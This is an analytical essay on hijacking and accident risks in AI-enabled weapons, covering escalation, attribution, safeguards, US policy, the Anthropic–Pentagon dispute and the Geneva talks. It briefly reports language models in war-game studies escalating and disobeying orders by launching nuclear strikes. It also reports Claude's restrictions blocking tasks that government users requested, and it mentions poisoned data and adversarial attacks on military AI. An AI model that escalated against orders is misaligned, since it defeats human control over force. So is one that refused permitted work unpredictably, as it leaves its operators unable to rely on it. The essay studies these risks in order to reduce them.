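In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) write that a single physical weapon out of control is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. It soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. They worry more about AI agents built for cyber-attacks, which need neither and can copy themselves.

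This seems right for one drone. A fleet that shares a model or an update channel is an intermediate case, because an attacker can copy bad software to every drone, but each drone still needs a battery, an explosive and someone to launch it. Suppose an army launches 2,400 drones a day at a steady rate, and each flies for half an hour. All of them carry software that turns them on their own side from noon onwards, and commanders need an hour to understand what is happening and stop the launches:

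- Drones in the air at noon: 2,400 / 48 = 50
- Drones launched in the next hour: 2,400 / 24 = 100

So 150 of the day's 2,400 drones would turn on their own side, and some would have no friendly target in reach. That would still be a disaster for the troops below. It would be far worse if the army launched all 2,400 in one raid, or if the drones had no video link and commanders took a day to work out where the explosions were coming from.

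To turn a crewed unit against its own side, an attacker has to persuade or deceive the people in it. Scharre notes that soldiers who received a radio order to attack friendly forces would probably dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick, and that they could recognise the coordinates of their own base as an error. A weapon that lacks the soldiers' understanding of context would accept both the order and the coordinates.

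People are easier to deceive when a lie fits what they expect, as it would have for the Patriot crews. False data on a shared map might also mislead many crews at once. But some crews will wait or ask questions, while an attacker who has corrupted one copy of a drone's software knows how all the other copies will behave.

### What different attackers would want

An **enemy at war** with the weapon's owner would welcome the destruction but might gain more if the owner stopped trusting the weapon. Accidentally shooting down the F-18 was enough to take Patriot largely out of the 2003 war, and an enemy who could stage one such shootdown might get the same result. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with the point that a weapon that merely stopped obeying orders could disrupt operations without attacking anything, as a minefield does.

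An enemy that uses its secret access to a weapon will usually lose that access, because the owner will look for the flaw and fix it. The enemy might therefore save a hijacking for the first day of a major offensive. Years without a hijacking would then be poor evidence that a fleet is secure.

An **armed group** is more likely to want a weapon it can use. It could buy or build a cheap drone, so hijacking makes more sense for a large armed drone that nobody would sell it. But a hijacked aircraft comes without spare parts, extra ammunition or a ground crew, so the group might get only one attack out of it.

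An insider may want money or revenge, and a government with influence over a supplier may want a hidden weakness to use in a later war. A state outside a dispute might want the two states in it to fight each other.

### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, the main fear about "catalytic nuclear war" was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war happened, and many people considered the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made such a war more plausible, because an instigator no longer needs a nuclear weapon or even a crude radioactive bomb.

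Johnson summarises his argument in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. One of his fictional scenarios goes roughly like this:

1. An armed group uses false data or a cyber-attack against two nuclear-armed rivals, and makes each of them think the other is responsible.
2. The rivals are already in a crisis and assume the worst, so they don't investigate carefully.
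3. One of them concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first.
4. The other sees this as unprovoked aggression, and a war begins.

In another scenario, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of a country's nuclear missile launchers on the move. In a third, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's generals planning an attack, and the video ends up in another country's AI intelligence system. Johnson accepts that such plots could fail, because software might expose the fake or the accused state might reassure the other country through private channels.

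His main real example is a false news report from 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The incident is alarming, but a threat on Twitter is far from a nuclear launch, and a public denial was enough to end it.

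None of these scenarios requires a hijacked weapon, but using one could make a false-flag attack more convincing. Close examination may expose a fake video. But if an outside state hijacked one country's drone and used it to kill another country's soldiers, the wreckage, serial numbers and launch record would all really be the first country's, so even careful investigators could blame the wrong culprit.

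The outside state would have to meet all the conditions for hijacking a weapon and also hide its role from both victims, or it would make enemies of them both. The victims would also have to quickly reach the wrong conclusion and act on it. Estonian officials favoured an innocent explanation for the stray drone that crashed in their country in August 2025, but Estonia is on good terms with Ukraine. Two rivals in a crisis would have less reason to look for an innocent explanation.

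Some evidence suggests that officials would be wary of a warning produced by AI. In two survey experiments reported in *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), American national security experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. But that caution depends on knowing that AI was involved. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, officials reportedly learned only late that a chatbot had produced the intelligence.

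### How one attack could lead to others

Accidents and hijackings could escalate in similar ways. One state's weapon kills another state's soldiers, though the first state didn't order the attack. The second state has little time to decide whether this is the start of a larger assault. The first state says it was unintended but can't prove it. The second state's forces retaliate, perhaps automatically, and the first state sees this as an unprovoked attack.

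Scharre describes how the first step might happen. In a period of high tension, a state might prefer to patrol a disputed area with autonomous armed drones because no crew would be at risk. A drone could then correctly recognise an enemy ship or radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime, and attack it even though the states were not yet at war and its commander wanted no attack.

A hijacking could be worse than an accident because the attacker chooses the moment and the target. A random fault will most likely occur in an ordinary week, when both governments have time to talk. A state that wanted a war between two others would wait until they were mobilising, then strike the target most likely to cause outrage.

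In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mainly with nuclear weapons, Horowitz (2026) replies to arguments of this kind. He points out that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have reasons not to automate the most dangerous decisions. He also stresses that evidence on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems is still scarce. His reply is strong for nuclear weapons, which leaders control very tightly, but weaker for cheap drones, which junior officers may launch by the hundred without asking national leaders.

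### The comparison with stock-market crashes

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a common worry about "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10% within minutes.

According to the first official report, which Scharre summarises, the crash began when an automated program sold a large number of shares in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and the price collapsed. Researchers have since disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with using his own algorithms to manipulate the market. If he contributed, the crash was partly an attack that exploited the predictable behaviour of other people's programs.

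Weapons resemble trading programs in some important ways. Rivals don't share their software, so nobody can test how their systems will interact. People may nominally supervise the systems but react too slowly. Stock markets now have "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre adds that war lacks this safeguard, the exchanges' best, because nobody can call a halt to both sides.

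But the comparison with automated trading overstates how fast most fighting is. A trading program can respond thousands of times, each in a fraction of a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and usually explodes there, so someone has to launch another. Few armed forces are known to let software start a counter-attack on another country without a person's approval. The comparison fits best where automated defences face each other at short range, such as two groups of warships with their missile defences switched on. It would become more accurate if armies automated their replies to attacks.

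### What happened in war games

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game with AI and autonomous systems in which the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. This could be dangerous in a real conflict, because a state might loosen control over its weapons as a threat and then have an accident. RAND concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a conflict.

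The report calls itself exploratory, and one game can only show that such escalation is conceivable. Nobody in 2020 could know how fast or how reckless future weapons would be, so the result depends partly on what the game's designers assumed. Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fictional conflicts in the Taiwan Strait to explore how AI-enabled weapons might unintentionally lead to a nuclear exchange. These scenarios also depend partly on assumptions, and they can show how states might end up at war but not how likely that is.

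Researchers have also let language models play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models, including GPT-4, could choose between actions such as trade talks, cyber-attacks and nuclear strikes. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. These results are good reasons not to put a language model in charge of a country's forces, but they are weak evidence about drones, whose software usually just recognises objects. All of the models tested are also now old.

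The most careful experiment, *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a commander on a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. Katunia had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that four teams learned the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

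All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft proposed military strikes, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, random assignment would have produced this split only one time in 35. The teams' discussions also support the result, since all three teams with dead airmen wanted to weaken Katunia's forces and two of them wanted to punish Katunia, but no drone team expressed either wish.

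The game had no opponent who could retaliate, and the players were mostly advising on a military response rather than answering to voters. Seven games is also a very small sample, although Lin-Greenberg found support for the result in a survey experiment with military officers.

### Does the loss of a machine calm things down?

Several real cases fit Lin-Greenberg's result. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States replied with a cyber-attack instead of bombs.

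So if a hijacked or faulty weapon destroyed only another state's drone, that state would probably be under less pressure to retaliate. More accidents may be of this kind as more forces become uncrewed. But the pressure is lower because no soldiers have died, whether or not the attacking weapon had a pilot. If a drone sank a crewed ship, the victims' government would face the same anger as the teams that lost the MC-12.

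Drones may also make confrontations more common. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg has argued that leaders are more willing to use force when none of their own people are in danger, which leads to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. The total risk depends on how often incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. For example, if drones cut the chance that an incident escalates from 10% to 2% but made incidents eight times as common, the number of escalations would still rise by 60% (8 × 0.2 = 1.6).

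### Mistaken attacks that did not lead to war

States have often held back after mistaken or unauthorised attacks. The shootdown of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, for example, did not lead to a full-scale war between Iran and the United States. The closest historical case to an attack that no government ordered came at a much more dangerous time, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow.

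President Kennedy did not retaliate immediately, but he said that if Soviet or Cuban forces fired on more aircraft, the United States should destroy the missile sites. A government may accept that one attack was a mistake but not believe the same of a second. A military can relieve a rogue officer of command before he fires again, but a flaw or a corrupted update in AI-enabled weapons could cause a second and third attack on the same afternoon, before the other government received an explanation for the first.

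The historical record is therefore reassuring about single incidents, but less so about incidents involving a fleet. The record is also short, and in the best-known cases people had at least a few hours to think.

### Proving that an attack was unintended

A state whose weapon has attacked someone by mistake will say so, but a state that attacked on purpose could say the same, so the victims can't tell from the claim alone whether the attack was deliberate. Scharre describes this problem in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Soviet officials could have called Washington to ask whether it had launched missiles, but the Americans would have denied it either way.

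AI makes it easier for a state to deny a deliberate attack, because people know that software fails. A state could sink a rival's patrol boat, blame a bug or an unknown hacker, and avoid some of the consequences. It couldn't do this often, because few would believe the excuse if a second supposed malfunction hit another valuable target. They would also doubt the state's explanation of any real accident later.

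Blaming the computer may not help a state even when it is telling the truth. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg ran experiments that asked American experts about accidents that killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the accident involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. Perhaps they blamed the rival for choosing to rely on such a weapon. People may decide differently in a real crisis than in a survey, but the result suggests that blaming the computer could make matters worse.

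A state would find it hard to prove technically that its weapon had been hijacked. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with verifying a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. There is no comparable measurement of an AI system that experts on both sides would accept. The state could hand over the weapon's logs, but it could have forged them, and a skilled hijacker might have deleted the evidence. Sharing the software would reveal military secrets to a rival.

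Actions that would put a real attacker at a disadvantage are more convincing than logs. A state that immediately grounds every weapon of the same type and pulls its ships back gives up its chance to follow the first strike with a second. The victims can see this happening even if they doubt the explanation. This works only if the state can still recall its weapons. Drones without a radio link can't be recalled, which is another of their drawbacks.

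A full investigation would finish far too late. The findings on the F-18 took well over a year to come out, even though the aircraft, the missile and the witnesses were all American.

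## What lowers the risk, and what do the rules require?

A state can't easily prove after an attack that its weapon malfunctioned or that someone hijacked it, so it has good reason to prevent both. Engineers know how to block several routes to hijacking and limit the harm a faulty weapon does, but they can't guarantee that a model will recognise its target. American policy requires many of these safeguards in general terms. International rules barely mention them, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding.

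### Authenticated commands and signed updates

An army can stop most impostors on a drone's control link with a short calculation. The operator's equipment and the drone hold the same secret key, and each command goes through three steps:

1. The operator's equipment combines the command, a message number and the key to calculate a short code, then sends the command, the number and the code.
2. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key.
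3. If the codes match and the number is higher than the last one, the drone obeys. Otherwise it ignores the message.

The message number prevents an enemy from replaying a recorded genuine command. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. An enemy who sent 1,000 guesses a second throughout a half-hour flight would have about one chance in 2,400 of getting a command accepted, and a longer code makes the chance negligible.

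This does not protect against jamming or false satellite positions. Its main drawback is that people have to manage the keys, which they do badly under pressure. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. A drone with the wrong key would ignore its own operator's order to abort. If every drone has a different key, a captured drone reveals only its own key, but soldiers then have thousands of keys to manage.

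Software updates need a different method, because an enemy who captures a drone may read any secret stored inside it. With digital signatures, the maker keeps the private key that signs updates, and the drone carries only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Signatures stop outsiders from installing their own software. They don't help if the attacker has broken into the maker's systems, and they don't catch honest mistakes, since a model that confuses harvesters with tanks can still have a valid signature.

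An old version of a drone's software with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a careful designer makes the drone reject any version older than the one installed. But then soldiers can't go back to the old version when a new one turns out to be worse.

The Pentagon has begun to regulate what goes into an update. Rules in force since 8 September 2026 require its developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. These records should help investigators trace a fault, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal a poisoned picture in a target recogniser's training data.

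### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

The most ambitious defence against intruders is software that engineers have formally proved correct. The proof, which a computer checks line by line, covers every situation its assumptions allow, while testing covers only some of the situations a program could encounter.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried this in a project called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of its test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer into compartments. A small program called seL4 controlled which memory and devices each compartment could use, and its developers had proved that it enforced those limits.

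*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016, Quanta Magazine) reports that in the summer of 2015 DARPA gave a team of hackers access to one compartment of a helicopter's computer system and six weeks to break into the rest, but they failed. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a later test over Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, in which hostile camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

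This is a strong result because the attackers started inside the machine, whereas many of the weapons in GAO's reports couldn't keep intruders out. But the proof covered only a small part of the helicopter. It assumed that the hardware worked as described, and it didn't cover the ordinary software inside the compartments, which is why the attackers could still damage some of it. It also couldn't show that incoming data were true, so a helicopter with flawless software would still end up in the wrong place if it navigated by a false satellite signal.

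The hardest thing to prove about an AI-enabled weapon is that its recogniser works, because a proof has to show that a program meets a specification, and nobody can define "tank" in terms of pixels. Researchers can prove narrower statements, such as that no change below a certain size will alter the label the recogniser gives a particular picture. This helps against adversarial inputs, but it doesn't show that the original label was correct.

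Proofs also take a lot of work. The developers of seL4 published their proof in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years of work on about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, proving the F-35's 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years. HACMS suggests that developers could reduce the work by proving the small program that separates the compartments and assuming that attackers will get into some of those compartments.

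### Limits on area and time

A weapon can carry a boundary and a time limit that its software may not exceed. These limits reduce accidents even if the recogniser doesn't improve. Suppose that 20 civilian vehicles an hour pass in front of a searching drone, and that it mistakes 1% of them for targets:

- In 15 minutes it sees five vehicles, so the chance that it attacks one is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.
- In two and a half hours it sees 50, so the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

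The same limits also restrict a hijacker if he can't change them, so they should be stored in a protected compartment, separate from the software that finds targets. A geographic boundary works only if the drone's position is accurate, because a false position shifts the boundary. The clock that enforces a time limit is harder to tamper with from outside.

Confining a drone to a set area means it will miss some targets. A launcher that drives out of the area just before the drone arrives will escape, and commanders who lose enough targets this way will be tempted to draw a larger area.

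Self-deactivation disarms a weapon that has found no target after a set time, so that it doesn't lie armed in a field or fall into enemy hands ready to use. The law already requires this of some mines. A 1996 protocol sets failure limits, unusually precise for a weapons rule, for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

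A device that disarms too easily wastes weapons, and an enemy who works out what triggers it may be able to trigger it on purpose. Disarming the explosive also leaves the computer intact, so an army that doesn't want its enemy to study the model has to encrypt or erase it as well. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones apparently did neither.

### Different models in one fleet

If 1,000 drones run four models in equal numbers instead of sharing one, a flaw in one model affects only 250 of them. An army that does this accepts more small failures in return for fewer large ones. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw:

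- With one model, there is a 5% chance that the whole fleet has a flaw.
- With four, the chance that at least a quarter of the fleet has one is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%, but the chance that all of it does is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

The last figure is right only if the models fail independently, and they probably won't. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each written separately, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Four recognisers trained on the same public photographs would presumably make many of the same mistakes.

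Using several different models also requires more testing. Showing that one model's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, so showing it for four models takes 120,000. An army that splits one test budget among four models could end up knowing very little about any of them.

### Attack exercises

In an attack exercise, a friendly team tries to break into a weapon or mislead it. These exercises find weaknesses that designers didn't imagine, and they can reveal whether a crew notices an intruder. They need scarce experts and keep weapons out of service, and they reduce the risk only if someone repairs the weaknesses the team finds. For one of the weapons GAO described, officials had left most of them unrepaired.

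HACMS tested whether intruders could break out of a compartment. A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), deals with attacks that may not require a break-in. It aims to build a team that can attack the AI in ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions, using methods such as poisoned data and physical patterns. SABER could supply badly needed evidence about how these attacks work on real military systems, but it doesn't seem to have published results yet.

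### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is one of the few official policies that address accidents and hijacking together. Its stated aim is to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. To that end it requires, among other things:

- realistic tests against an enemy who adapts
- weapons that finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break it off or ask the operator
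- protection against tampering and cyber-attack
- new tests after changes to a weapon, including changes that come from machine learning.

It also prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing a target that no operator selected if the communications link fails. A last-mile drone that loses its link may therefore continue towards the vehicle its operator chose, but it would break the rule if it lost sight of that vehicle behind some trees and locked on to a similar one.

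The 2012 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons already counted enemy interference among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. According to DoD ManTech, an official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". Kahn (2023) agrees in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*.

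The directive has two large gaps. It doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reports, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Waivers are most likely in wartime, when an army is also most likely to rush a weapon into use. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waivers and to the vagueness of key terms. A Pentagon statement implied that no weapon had been through the review, which Breaking Defense took to mean that either no programme had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers.

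A 2021 Pentagon memo added six principles for "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO asked officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects how far their projects followed the principles. Most had at least begun to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these gaps. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and didn't expect to fill the rest.

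### Fewer testers

The directive's requirements depend heavily on people who can check whether they are met. Defense Secretary Hegseth justified the deep May 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office by saying that much of its work was redundant. Some duplication is likely because the military services test their own weapons. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to judge it favorably, and the office exists to provide an independent assessment.

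The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would give the office the added job of checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The draft would also turn the directive's review into law and require ways to stop a weapon, a fail-safe that returns control to a person, and records of how each weapon chose its targets.

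The most useful part for studying accidents is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could supply the counts that are missing today if units report honestly and someone also records how often they use each weapon.

Another section of the draft would create a robotics command with authority to test its own systems in realistic conditions, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That would bring testers closer to users, but it would also make them less independent. Neither provision had become law by October.

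Officials are under pressure from the top to act quickly. In November Hegseth told them to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Delay can cost lives, but if nobody records mistaken shots and near misses as carefully, an official will look safest when he approves every request quickly.

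### The doctrine and the missing update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. The document is more open to autonomy than official statements suggest. According to NDTV, it says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use.

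Under the doctrine, AI would compare target data from several sources, which would make mistakes less likely. Targeting experts also suggested an automatic check against public maps, which might have flagged the school in Minab. But a second source that seems independent can repeat the first one's error if both copied the same database.

Two months later, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. One of its four pillars requires AI to be reliable, controllable and protected from "unauthorized interference", according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI. It sets a 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 and requires the directive to be reviewed every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

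The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had released nothing by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, and no new text seems to have come out since. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the update keeps the senior review, the rule on lost links or the duty to test again after changes.

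### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which shut it out of defence work.

**Are the models reliable enough?** Anthropic says they aren't yet, and that people should make the final decision to use force. The evidence on language models supports caution. They state false things fluently, as the chatbot apparently did about the Chinese cargo ship, and no one has published a test showing that one can safely choose targets. But Anthropic's claim doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. The Phalanx gun has worked without a language model since 1980, and the drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine seem to use narrow recognition software.

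The Pentagon's defenders can argue that permission for all lawful uses isn't a decision to put Claude in charge of a weapon, because the directive's tests and reviews would still apply. A Pentagon official said in June that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. However, the testing office is shrinking and the reviews can be waived, which weakens the defenders' argument.

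**Should a supplier be able to restrict a model in military use?** On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Built-in restrictions on Anthropic's model, Claude, had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in one overseas operation. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

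Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds limits into its product. In a separate case in August, a federal judge in California had found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

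The Pentagon's worry is a real safety concern. A model that refuses at the wrong moment fails as Patriot did at Dhahran, and a supplier who can retrain a model has the kind of access a hijacker would want. There is also a democratic argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how their forces fight.

A restriction that both the supplier and the army know about works much like a limit on the area or time in which a weapon can operate. Soldiers can test it before they depend on the weapon, whereas a hidden weakness surprises them. An army could also keep its own fixed copy of a model so that the supplier couldn't change it during a war, though any refusals trained into that copy would remain. A buyer has good reason to listen when a maker believes its product isn't fit for a purpose, even if the buyer makes the final decision.

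### What Geneva agreed

The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a few states can delay a decision.

In September 2026 a group of experts from these states finished a report to prepare for the review conference. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply. But the United States and Russia insisted on changes. IANS reports that the text no longer requires people to review targets that AI has selected.

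It also lost its references to design and development. This matters for hijacking because engineers decide on signed updates, protected compartments and clean training data before anyone uses the weapon. An earlier draft had provisions on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for strengthening them.

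The United States prefers something closer to guidelines, arguing that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey support this position, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Turkey said it would accept the agreed elements only if they created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

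The review conference in November ended with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" that leaves a treaty possible, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

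According to Anews, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. These states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as other states did with landmines, but that treaty wouldn't bind the United States or Russia, two of the main developers of these weapons.

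The American argument is partly right. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to review new weapons. A weapon so erratic that nobody could direct it at a military target should fail such a review. But Article 36 sets no failure rate and doesn't mention hacking. The clearest international text on hijacking is a set of non-binding guiding principles that the Geneva group adopted in 2019. Under these principles, states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or buy such weapons.

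### Agreements on incidents

Rival states have long had agreements for handling accidents, and some can work even when the two sides distrust each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. The word "unauthorised" extends the agreement to stolen weapons as well as faulty ones, but it applies only to nuclear weapons.

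The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with close encounters between ships and aircraft. It required crews to keep clear of each other, prohibited simulated attacks, and set up regular meetings where officers could discuss what had gone wrong. But it defined an aircraft as a manned craft and a warship as one with a crew under naval discipline so, read literally, it doesn't cover drones or robot boats.

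In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States could agree on how their machines should operate near each other, how to signal that a vehicle is autonomous, and whom to call when one acts unexpectedly. They wouldn't have to reveal their software, which makes this easier than verifying a ban. However, a state can't promise that a machine will comply if it can't predict what the machine will do, and a hijacker won't follow the agreed signals.

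The owner of a drone without a radio link couldn't make it harmless but could tell the other side roughly where it was heading and how long its battery would last.
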